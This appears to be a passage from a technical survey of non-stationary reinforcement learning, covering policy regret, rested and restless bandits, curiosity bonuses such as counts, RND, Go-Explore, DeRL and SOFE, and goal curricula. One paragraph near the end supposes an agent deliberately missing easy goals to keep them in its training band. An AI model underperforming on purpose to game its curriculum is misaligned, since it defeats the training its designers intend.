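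A third common objective is the average reward per day over an infinite future. Always walking averages 8, and always running averages 0. A robot that runs for $k$ days and then walks forever averages $8 \times 0.99^k$, so even one day of running lowers the average. In the machine example of the previous section, hard use was better under the same objective, because the machine would end up worn whatever the operator did. If the robot's motors also rusted at a steady rate, every policy would average zero in the long run, and this objective could not be used to choose between them.

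A robot with the right model of wear can thus behave exactly like one with the wrong model if its objective gives too little weight to the future. It runs even if it knows precisely what running does to its motors. Correcting the objective doesn't correct the model, or vice versa, and a robot with a passive model, which treats wear as an outside change, runs whatever the horizon or discount factor.

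### External regret and policy regret

Researchers often judge a learning method by its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of what some alternative would have earned. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, which means the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. When regret is linear, it grows in proportion to $T$ and the average shortfall stays about the same.

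The usual measure is external regret. It compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, but keeps the environment as the agent's actual behaviour left it. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$, which may depend on every action so far. External regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr]$$

with an expectation in front if the agent's choices are random. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that this measure loses much of its meaning when the environment responds to the agent. It describes a situation that could never arise, in which the environment reacts to one sequence of actions while the agent secretly plays another. They defined policy regret instead, which lets the environment respond to the alternative:

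$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(a,\dots,a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr]$$

The robot that always runs has no external regret, because on each day, given the state of its motors, walking would have earned less. Its policy regret is zero for the first 47 days, then grows as its motors wear out, by about 2 a day at first and nearly 8 a day by the end of a year, when it reaches about 1,946. The walking robot's external regret grows by 2 a day, because running on its unworn motors would always have earned 10, but its policy regret is zero over any period longer than 47 days. Over a long working life, external regret therefore ranks the running robot higher even though the walking robot earns more.

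Arora and colleagues warned that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives look bad, without learning to choose good actions. The running robot does this by damaging its motors, which lowers what walking would have earned. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* takes up the relation between the two measures, and asks whether low policy regret implies low external regret. The walking robot shows that in general it doesn't. (*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also notes that external regret does have a clear meaning when the environment ignores the agent's past actions.)

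The same reversal occurs in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) give a repeated version in which players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, they earn 0.6 each, but their external regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. This is because external regret counts each round of cooperation as a missed chance to earn more by defecting, ignoring the retaliation that would follow.

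### Bounded and unbounded memory

The theory of regret treats the environment as an adversary that sets the rewards. An adversary can be any rule that turns the agent's actions into rewards, and it need not be hostile. The adversary's memory is the number of past rounds that can affect the present reward.

Arora and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment's memory is unlimited. Their proof uses an action that the agent has some probability $p$ of choosing in the first round. If the agent chooses it, every later reward is 0. Otherwise, every later reward is 1. The agent loses an average of $p$ in every later round because it could not have known that its first choice mattered. Its external regret is zero because all actions earn the same reward after the first round.

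A robot that doesn't know whether running causes wear is in a similar position. If it never runs and running is harmless, it loses 2 a day. If it runs once to find out and running does cause wear, it gains 2 that day but loses 0.08 on every later day. No strategy can keep regret sublinear in both cases, though in this example trying once is a much smaller mistake than never running.

The prospects are better if the effects of an action wear off, as when a motor overheats and then cools down. For an adversary with a memory of $m$ rounds, Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret by having it repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and then learn from the batch's average reward. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch still show the effects of earlier actions. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds,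 and $\tau$ is larger than $m$, the policy regret of the new one is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term is the original regret, with every batch counted as $\tau$ rounds. The second accounts for the rounds after each change of action, and the third for any rounds left over at the end. Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When the original regret grows like $\sqrt{J}$, as it does for the best algorithms with a fixed set of actions, the best batch length is proportional to $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the best batch length for a million rounds is about 100, and the regret is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

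The method doesn't require $m$ as an input, but its guarantee gets weaker as $m$ grows. The guarantee does not cover RoboToy, where a single day of running affects all later returns.

Arora and colleagues could not say whether another method might improve on $T^{2/3}$. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, showed that no method can, apart from logarithmic factors, if the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. They considered an agent that loses a fixed amount of reward each time it changes its action, which amounts to a memory of one round. Their adversary makes the rewards of all actions rise and fall together, with one action always slightly better than the rest. The agent can find that action only by switching back and forth, and it loses reward with every switch. If the agent instead sees the rewards of all actions each round, it can keep its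 regret to order $\sqrt{T}$.

### Adaptive opponents in Markov games

In these results, each action is a single choice, with no state to track. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games, which are MDPs where the next state and the reward depend on the actions of two players. In each episode, the opponent chooses its policy in response to the learner's current and earlier policies. One example in the paper is a government that sets taxes while its citizens decide where to live.

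If the opponent has unlimited memory, linear regret is again unavoidable, but limiting its memory is no longer enough to keep regret low. If the opponent can change how it responds from one episode to the next, worst-case regret grows exponentially with episode length. Even if the opponent has a short memory and always responds by the same rule, the learner may have to try every policy. With $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, there are $A^{HS}$ deterministic policies. Two actions, ten states and ten steps give about $10^{30}$.

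The opponent may respond to two almost identical policies in entirely different ways, so the learner can't infer its response to one from its response to the other. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree on what to do in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. (With a longer memory, the condition applies to sequences of policies.) The learner can then apply what it observes about one policy to others. Under this assumption, Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for any fixed memory length. This is better than $T^{2/3}$ because the game and the opponent's rule stay fixed, whereas the adversary of Dekel and colleagues can change the rewards arbitrarily over time.

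Consistency is plausible for opponents who pursue their own interests, but it excludes some ordinary behaviour, such as a driver becoming more cautious everywhere after seeing a self-driving car brake badly at one junction. It is unclear whether a weaker condition would be enough. The algorithms are impractical for large problems because, although they no longer have to try every policy, they still have to search through an exponentially large set of them.

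*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) removes the assumption that the learner sees the full state. It still assumes that similar policies produce similar responses, and it also requires short runs of observations to carry enough information to tell different sets of game rules apart. The algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes, but stops early if the data contradict the model it used to choose that policy. The maximum length of a stretch doubles each time. The algorithm's policy regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no method can achieve a better rate. The result extends to opponents whose memory fades geometrically without ever ending, but it doesn't cover permanent wear, which never fades.

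Liu and colleagues object that earlier work on repeated games compares the agent with a fixed action, which rules out retaliation and forgiveness. They compare the agent with strategies that respond to the history of play and may change over time. This stricter comparison makes sublinear regret impossible without further conditions, including that players respond similarly to similar histories and that the comparison strategy doesn't change too much.

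### Rested and restless bandits

The simplest problems with active or passive change are multi-armed bandits. The agent repeatedly chooses, or pulls, one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward. A rested arm changes only when the agent pulls it. For example, a listener may tire of a music genre as a service keeps recommending it. A restless arm changes whether or not the agent pulls it, as news goes out of date. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) traces the two kinds to papers by Gittins in 1979 and Whittle in 1988.

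Rested arms are a case of active change, and restless arms can be too. *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) allows a restless arm to follow one law when the agent pulls it and another when the agent doesn't, which gives the agent some influence. In more recent work, the rewards of a restless arm usually depend on time alone.

RoboToy is not a rested bandit, because running also lowers the return from walking. If running wore out only the parts used for running, a robot that chose the better action each day would run for 23 days, until running earned less than 8, and then walk for the rest of its life. Over 100 days it would earn 822.4, the most possible, whereas the same rule earns 634 in RoboToy. Active change therefore doesn't by itself make choosing day by day a mistake, but it can when an action affects the future value of other actions. *Preferences Evolve And So Should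 Your Bandits* models a case closer to RoboToy, in which a state depends on all past choices and affects the reward of every arm.

Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, study arms whose rewards can only fall. If all the arms are rested, or all are restless, an agent that knew the current rewards would do best by taking the largest one each round. Their algorithm, RAW-UCB, has to estimate the rewards from noisy observations. For each arm, it averages the latest observation, the latest two, the latest three and so on, and adds a margin for noise to each average. Since rewards never rise, each result is probably an upper limit on the arm's next reward. The algorithm pulls the arm whose lowest limit is highest. It is near-optimal in both cases without being told which one applies.

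This guarantee fails when a problem has both kinds of arm. Suppose a restless arm gives a reward of 0.5 for the first 50 rounds and then nothing, while a rested arm gives 1 for its first 50 pulls and then nothing. An agent that takes the larger reward each round uses up the rested arm while the restless one expires, for a total of 50. Pulling the restless arm for the first 50 rounds and then the rested arm earns 75. But if the rested arm kept giving 1 forever, pulling the restless arm first would be a mistake, and an agent can't tell in advance which case it is in. Seznec and colleagues prove that every learning method has linear regret in some problem with one arm of each kind. Hybrid change can therefore be harder to handle than active or passive change alone.

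*Restless-UCB, an Efficient and Low-complexity Algorithm for Online Restless Bandits* (Wang, Huang and Lui, 2020) obtains regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for restless arms that move randomly among a fixed set of states, so their rewards can rise as well as fall.

Rested arms that improve with use are harder for an agent to handle than those that wear out. In *Rising Rested Bandits*, Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024) give the example of choosing among several optimisation algorithms, each of which makes progress only while it is running. The best strategy is to play only the arm with the highest total reward over the whole period, but finding that arm requires knowing how much each one will improve. Two arms can look identical for a fixed share of the $T$ available rounds before one becomes better. Worst-case regret is therefore linear, at least about $T/64$, even if an arm's improvement never grows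 from one pull to the next. Fiandri and colleagues obtain regret of order $T^{2/3}$ under further conditions on how fast the improvement tails off. An arm that stops improving early soon behaves like an ordinary arm with a constant reward.

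## How does a curious agent change its own reward?

An agent that earns reward for new experiences reduces that reward by having them, much as pulling an arm in a rested bandit can lower that arm's reward. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes an early design he had proposed shortly before. A world model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, while a controller chooses the actions and earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The controller therefore learns to bring about situations that the world model predicts incorrectly. But the world model learns from those situations, so its errors and the controller's reward both shrink. The controller gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and turns to something the model cannot yet predict.

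Researchers call a reward of this kind intrinsic, because the agent computes it for itself, and call the environment's own reward extrinsic. A curious agent usually maximises a weighted sum of the two,

$$r = r^e + \lambda r^i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much curiosity counts. The usual purpose is practical. If the extrinsic reward is rare enough, an agent that explores by acting at random may never find it, and the intrinsic reward gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

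### Counts, prediction errors and random networks

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has been in a state:

$$r^i = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

Here $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the state the agent has just entered, including the current one, and $\beta$ scales the bonus. The bonus is $\beta$ on the first visit, $\beta/2$ on the fourth and $\beta/10$ on the hundredth.

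Counting fails when the agent sees through a camera, because hardly any image occurs twice. One alternative is the pseudo-count, an estimate of $N$ that also rises when the agent visits similar states. Another is to reward prediction errors, as Schmidhuber did. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, do this with features, a short list of numbers $\psi(s)$ that a neural network extracts from the image. A second network predicts the next features from the present ones and the action, and the agent earns

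$$r^i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\|\hat\psi(s') - \psi(s')\bigr\|^2$$

where $\hat\psi(s')$ is the prediction and $\eta$ a scaling factor. To obtain the features, Pathak and colleagues train the first network to work out which action the agent took from the images before and after it. Leaves moving in the breeze are no help with that, so the network has no reason to represent them. With this bonus as its only reward, an agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

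Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replace the prediction of the future with an arbitrary exercise. They fix a neural network $f$ with random weights and train a second network, $\hat f$, to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$r^i = \bigl\|\hat f(s') - f(s')\bigr\|^2$$

$\hat f$ is accurate only on inputs like those it has trained on, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a state is, even though the output of $f$ has no meaning in itself. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained $\hat f$ on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and the more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the error on new images of that digit.

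The first of these bonuses depends on a table of counts, and the others depend on the weights of a network. The agent's visits change both the counts and the weights.

### Two rooms

Suppose a hallway leads to two rooms, A and B, and the agent has entered neither. It earns a count bonus with $\beta = 1$ in both rooms, and room B also gives an extrinsic reward of 0.1 per visit. After each visit, the agent returns to the hallway and picks the room with the larger sum of bonus and extrinsic reward.

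| Choice | Total in A | Total in B | Agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | A |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | B |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | A |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | B |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.55 | A |

Entering B lowers the bonus there and makes A the better choice, and entering A does the reverse.

The agent eventually follows the extrinsic reward, but this can take many visits. It may enter A as many as 99 times before the reward for another visit falls to the 0.1 that B always offers. If $\beta$ were 10, it might enter A nearly 10,000 times. A bonus that lasts too long therefore keeps the agent from its task, while one that is too small or fades too fast leaves it with no reason to explore. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the final policy away from the best one.

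### Spent bonuses and lost frontiers

The agent in the hallway knew how much reward each room would give, but a learning agent has to estimate this, and its estimates lag behind the bonuses. Suppose a room gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit and nothing afterwards. If the agent's estimate is 1 after the first visit and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, it will still be about 0.35 after ten more visits. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) observes that agents with such estimates explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

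Two common habits of implementation make the lag worse, according to Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer records each bonus at its value on the day of the visit, the agent keeps learning from rewards that are no longer available. Many agents also update their policy mainly between episodes. Such an agent can go to the most novel state it knows and stay there until the episode ends, although the novelty wore off in the first few steps. Whitney and colleagues connect these faults to an earlier finding that no bonus method beat plain random exploration across the full set of Atari games, a standard benchmark. (Bonuses did help on some games where rewards are very rare.)

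Using up the bonuses along a path can also keep an agent from returning to unexplored places beyond it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore* and illustrate it with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, then by chance wanders into the east one and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still earn it plenty of reward, but it has already collected the bonuses on the path there. It has probably also forgotten the way, because neural networks tend to lose old skills while training on new data. Ecoffet and colleagues describe intrinsic reward as "a consumable resource". They argue that letting it slowly grow back would not solve the problem, since the agent could repeat the same cycle indefinitely.

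The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next, Go-Explore scored 43,763 on average without any game-specific knowledge. The best methods based on bonuses averaged around 11,500.

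This is weak evidence about detachment in particular. The two mazes are a thought experiment, and Go-Explore benefited from resetting the game to archived states, which a physical robot cannot do. Returning before exploring also prevents a different problem, derailment, in which random exploratory actions throw the agent off course on its way back to a promising state. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a count bonus found no reward in a billion frames of training, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues attributed this failure to derailment, because the agent never learned to grasp the object reliably.

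### Rewards that never run out

Unpredictable noise causes the opposite problem by keeping the reward from falling. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could watch static on a television forever, because it could never learn to predict the next frame. Schmidhuber recognised this flaw in 1991. Rewards based on visit counts have the same flaw, because every frame of static is a new state.

Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent in Montezuma's Revenge for errors in predicting the next observation, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could not reliably predict which room it would be in after a step near the boundary. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one using random network distillation. Random network distillation avoids this problem because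 its prediction target, the output of $f$, is fully determined by the observation.

After that agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in its experience. It also seldom saved its keys for the last two doors of the first level, because opening nearer doors earned reward at once. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus works for short-term choices but not for plans that require giving up an early reward for a later one.

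Schmidhuber's answer to noise was to reward learning progress, the amount by which the world model improves, rather than its errors. In simplified form,

$$r^i = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

where the two terms are the model's expected error in a situation before and after it learns from its latest experience there. Static earns nothing because the error stays high, and a familiar room earns nothing because the error is already low. Schmidhuber reports a test in a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others predictable. The world model's error on the predictable ones fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random.

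Learning progress is harder to measure in larger problems. Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to do it in 2017, and a year later Burda and colleagues still considered the available methods computationally demanding and difficult to scale. Learning progress is also as non-stationary as the rewards it was meant to improve on, because whatever the agent learns leaves it less to learn.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

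If a changing bonus disturbs the agent's estimates of extrinsic return, the agent can estimate the return from bonuses separately. Morere and Ramos's agent learns one value function, $Q$, from extrinsic rewards and another, $U$, from exploration rewards, and chooses actions using $Q + \kappa U$. Setting $\kappa$ to zero stops the exploration immediately, whereas an agent with a single estimate would first have to unlearn the old bonuses.

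Burda and colleagues also used separate value estimates for the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They expected this to help because only the intrinsic reward is non-stationary, but a single estimate did slightly better when they compared the two directly, with both returns ending when the game ended. They kept separate estimates because these let the agent discount the two rewards differently and count future novelty beyond the end of a game.

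Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, go further by training two policies in a method called DeRL. An exploration policy maximises the sum of both rewards and gathers all the data, while an exploitation policy learns from the same data using only the extrinsic rewards. They varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100 and found that a small change could determine whether ordinary curious agents learned anything. DeRL was generally less sensitive to $\lambda$, and on some tasks it reached high returns in up to 40% fewer training episodes than the best ordinary agent.

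The drawback is that the exploitation policy has to learn from behaviour that isn't its own. One set of tasks requires the agent to walk down a hallway, stop at a goal and stay there, which curiosity gives a policy little incentive to do. On the easiest of these tasks, an ordinary agent with a count bonus averaged 0.85, while one version of DeRL averaged −0.13. Keeping the two policies similar during training made the results steadier.

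Whitney and colleagues also separate the policies, but train the exploring policy on the bonus alone. They recompute each bonus whenever the agent reuses an old experience, which removes stale rewards from the replay buffer. The exploring policy still has to maximise a reward that changes as it acts.

### Putting the counts into the state

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) make this objection to DeRL and propose removing the change in reward itself. Their method, Stationary Objectives For Exploration (SOFE), lets the agent observe the numbers used to compute its bonus.

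A variant of the hallway example shows what an agent gains from seeing which rooms it has visited. Suppose there are two rooms, the agent earns a bonus of 1 for its first visit to each room in an episode and nothing for later visits, and it has time for two visits. If its policy depends only on its position, it faces the same decision twice. It earns 1 by always choosing the same room, or 1.5 on average by tossing a coin. An agent that can see which room it has visited goes to the other one and earns 2. With ten rooms and ten visits, an agent that chooses at random earns about 6.5 on average, and one that can see its past visits earns 10.

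In general, the bonus is a function $B(s,a,s' \mid \phi)$, where $\phi$ denotes the statistics that determine it. For a count bonus, $\phi$ is the table of counts. SOFE replaces the state $s$ with $(s,\phi)$. As with the task variable $z$ earlier, enlarging the state makes the problem stationary, provided that the next value of $\phi$ depends only on its present value and the latest transition. Counts satisfy this condition because the visited state's count rises by one and the others don't change. A curious agent already computes $\phi$ to reward itself, so it doesn't need to maintain a belief about $\phi$, unlike a robot that has to infer the wear in its motors.

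Creus Castanyer and colleagues apply the idea to two other bonuses. One rewards states that are improbable under a bell curve fitted to the states visited so far, and here $\phi$ is the curve's mean and variance. (Strictly, updating a running mean also takes the number of observations, which those two figures don't contain.) The other, E3B, extends counts to images. It represents each state by features $\psi(s)$ and adds up their products in a matrix, $C$:

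$$r^i = \psi(s')^{\top} C^{-1}\, \psi(s'), \qquad C = \sum_t \psi(s_t)\,\psi(s_t)^{\top}$$

If every state had its own feature, this bonus would equal $1/N(s')$. SOFE adds $C$, or only its diagonal, to the state. This does not capture changes in the network that computes $\psi$, which is also learning. For prediction error and random network distillation, $\phi$ would have to include all the weights of the predicting network, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not attempt.

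Their clearest evidence comes from mazes, where they trained agents with the same count bonus, with and without $\phi$. In one maze, the agent needed 75 coordinated actions to reach the only extrinsic reward. Three of the four learning algorithms came close to the best possible return, but only when they could see the counts. One of those three had a memory, so it could in principle have kept count by itself. In another test, they gave trained agents a false table that showed every place but one as visited, and the agents headed for the unvisited place. An agent that can read counts has some protection against detachment, since the table would still show the unexplored half of the west maze.

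The results were similar with E3B. In procedurally generated mazes, where every episode has a new layout and new graphics, the agent reached the goal consistently only with SOFE.

### DeepSea

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL on DeepSea, an $N \times N$ grid. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, but each move to the right gives a penalty of $0.01/N$, which discourages the moves it needs to reach the goal. The best possible return is 0.99. An agent that moves at random on a grid of size 30 succeeds about once in a billion episodes.

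They ran both methods with three standard algorithms. DQN learns action values from a replay buffer, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. The table gives average returns, all with a count bonus.

| Grid size | DQN: DeRL | DQN: SOFE | A2C: DeRL | A2C: SOFE | PPO: DeRL | PPO: SOFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
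| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

On the largest grid, SOFE with DQN reached 0.42, while the best version of DeRL reached 0.10. SOFE with DQN also had the highest score at sizes 20 and 24, though at 24 its lead over DeRL with PPO was only 0.02. It lost at sizes 10 and 14. With A2C, SOFE did worse than DeRL at every size except 24, where their scores were nearly equal. SOFE won seven of the fifteen comparisons in which both methods used the same algorithm.

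SOFE's lead over DeRL at size 30 is also less certain than it seems. SOFE's score has a standard deviation of 0.33, and DeRL's averages come from Schäfer and colleagues' published runs, which used a different setup. The comparison lacks an agent with a count bonus but without $\phi$, so we can't tell whether the augmented state caused the gain. Schäfer and colleagues did test ordinary agents with count bonuses. Their A2C agent scored 0.74 at size 20, slightly more than SOFE's best, and their PPO agent scored 0.20 at size 30, twice as much as any version of DeRL. SOFE's advantage on the hardest grid may well be real, but the maze experiments are better evidence that seeing the counts helps.

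### The cost of the larger state

SOFE replaces a changing reward with a much larger set of states. Recording only whether the agent has visited each of twenty rooms multiplies the number of states by more than a million. If counts accumulate over the agent's whole life, no augmented state ever recurs, because the counts only rise. A method that kept a separate estimate for each state could therefore never reuse what it learned, so SOFE depends on the neural network treating similar tables of counts alike. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesise that networks are better at generalising over more states than at maximising a reward that keeps changing, and their experiments mostly support this for maps of modest size. They also tested counts that reset each episode, which are less demanding because the same tables can recur.

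SOFE adds a moderate amount of computation for small maps. In the mazes, a second image-processing network reads the table of counts, which has 1,024 entries. For E3B, the full matrix is 512 by 512, or about 262,000 numbers, although its diagonal has only 512. Training two policies, as DeRL does, has its own drawbacks, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues consider SOFE far simpler.

The methods also solve different problems. SOFE makes the sum of the two rewards easier to maximise, but the agent still maximises that sum, so in the example with rooms A and B it would enter A up to 99 times. DeRL's exploitation policy is trained without the bonus, so it would learn to choose B if the data were good enough. A designer could use both methods by giving the counts only to the exploration policy.

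### Curiosity bonuses in 2025 and 2026

A stationary bonus can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what a perfect maximiser of each bonus would find out, setting aside the difficulty of learning. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, at an unknown time, or never ring. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. In play mode, the display keeps showing digits and colours that depend partly on the buttons the agent presses but follow rules it already knows.

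Inspection is more informative than play, because the agent hears the alarm in either mode and could simulate the display for itself. Yet an agent that maximises a common form of count bonus over 64 steps or more always chooses play, because the display keeps producing labels it has seldom seen. Rewards for surprising observations or for influence over future observations lead to the same choice. Rewards for information gained about the machine can do better. If there are finitely many possibilities, each with some initial probability, the total undiscounted information gain is always higher for the policy that learns strictly more. That supports Schmidhuber's preference for progress over error, but the result concerns ideal agents that update their beliefs exactly, and it doesn't make progress easier to measure.

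Researchers have begun to use curiosity bonuses in training language models to reason. In a common method, the model writes out its reasoning on a problem with a checkable answer and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the reward is sparse because the intermediate steps are not rewarded, and lists novelty bonuses among five ways to explore. *CDE*, by Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), uses two such bonuses. One rewards answers to which the model gave a low probability, and the other rewards disagreement among several estimates of the expected return. Their analysis indicates that the first penalises confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers, and it links the second to count bonuses.

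*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a method in which the model judges its own answers by their consistency. The answers tend to become more alike during training, which leaves less to compare, so the method includes a similar bonus for improbable steps.

These bonuses change with the agent's behaviour just as the older ones do. Training on an unusual answer makes the model more likely to give it again, so the answer earns a smaller bonus next time. SOFE's remedy is hardly practical here, since $\phi$ would include the language model's weights. Designers limit the bonus instead. *Count Counts* (2025), which brings count bonuses to reasoning, warns that rewarding novelty at every step encourages aimless exploration. It excludes irrelevant text from the calculation, such as computer code when the model must solve a mathematics problem without tools. It also corrects the common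 practice of adding up the standard deviations of individual steps. For 100 independent steps, each with a standard deviation of 1, that practice gives a bonus of 100, but the standard deviation of the total is only 10.

Go-Explore's approach may suit language models better than robots, because the state of a piece of reasoning is the text so far, and a model can return exactly to any earlier point. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) finds the points in a solution where the model was most uncertain and has it try several continuations from each. On AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the paper reports steadier training and a larger share of fully correct solutions. The gains come from returning to uncertain points and using the results as feedback, so they do not show that rewarding a model for novelty improves its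 reasoning.

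## How can an agent set itself goals that are neither too easy nor too hard?

A novelty bonus leads an agent to places it has seldom visited, but reaching a place once does not mean the agent can reach it on request. The agent can learn to do so by practising goals. It then uses a goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a|s,g)$, which takes a goal $g$ as an input along with the state $s$. The simplest reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

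With such a reward, an agent that fails every time it tries a goal receives a reward of 0 for every attempt and cannot tell the better attempts from the worse. If it always succeeds, it has little left to learn. The useful goals are those it reaches some of the time, and these change as it practises. Each goal is a stationary task, but the distribution of tasks depends on the agent's skill, which depends on the goals it has practised. In the terms used earlier, the goal is the task variable $z$, and the change is active because an agent that had learned more slowly would now face different goals.

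### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an algorithm called Goal GAN on this idea. They measure difficulty by $R^g(\pi_i)$, the probability that the agent's policy in training round $i$ reaches goal $g$ within a time limit. The agent practises goals for which

$$R_{\min} \le R^g(\pi_i) \le R_{\max}$$

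with limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in all their experiments. Suppose a robot is learning to walk to points at three distances, and its success rates develop as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | 2 metres | 4 metres | 6 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Later still | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

At first, only the 2-metre goal is worth practising. By the second row, that goal has become too easy and the 4-metre goal has entered the band, because a robot that can walk 2 metres will sometimes manage 4. Florensa and colleagues rely on this effect, assuming that a policy trained on some goals will at least occasionally reach others nearby.

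Testing every possible goal would take too many attempts, so two neural networks learn to propose suitable ones. The first goals come from places the untrained policy happened to reach. After each round of practice, the algorithm labels the goals it used as inside or outside the band of suitable difficulty. A discriminator network learns to recognise the goals inside the band, and a generator network learns to turn random numbers into goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. The policy practises these new goals, and the cycle repeats.

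The band is less precise than its limits suggest, because the algorithm estimates most success rates from at most four attempts. These estimates can't fall between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1, so in effect a goal is in the band if the agent has both reached it and missed it at least once. A goal that the agent reaches 95% of the time still has a 19% chance of counting as intermediate after four attempts.

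Even so, the method works well. In a maze with several branching paths, the average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 0.014 in round 1 to 0.53 in round 10 and 0.98 in round 100. Florensa and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach any point in a U-shaped maze. Only about 20% of its training goals were in the band, but this share held steady as the robot improved, and the robot learned faster than with goals chosen uniformly at random. It learned more slowly when they trained the generator on all attempted goals, whatever their difficulty. This is good evidence that matching goals to the agent's skill helped, not just using a generator.

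The method also depends on the agent ignoring its influence over which goals it is set. An agent that maximised its successes over its whole life could miss easy goals one time in ten. This would keep those goals in the band, so the agent could succeed 90% of the time without learning anything harder. Florensa and colleagues train the policy only to reach its current goal, so it gains nothing by missing easy ones. RoboToy wore out its motors because it ignored its influence on later days, but here ignoring later effects lets the curriculum move on to harder goals.

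### Difficulty and progress

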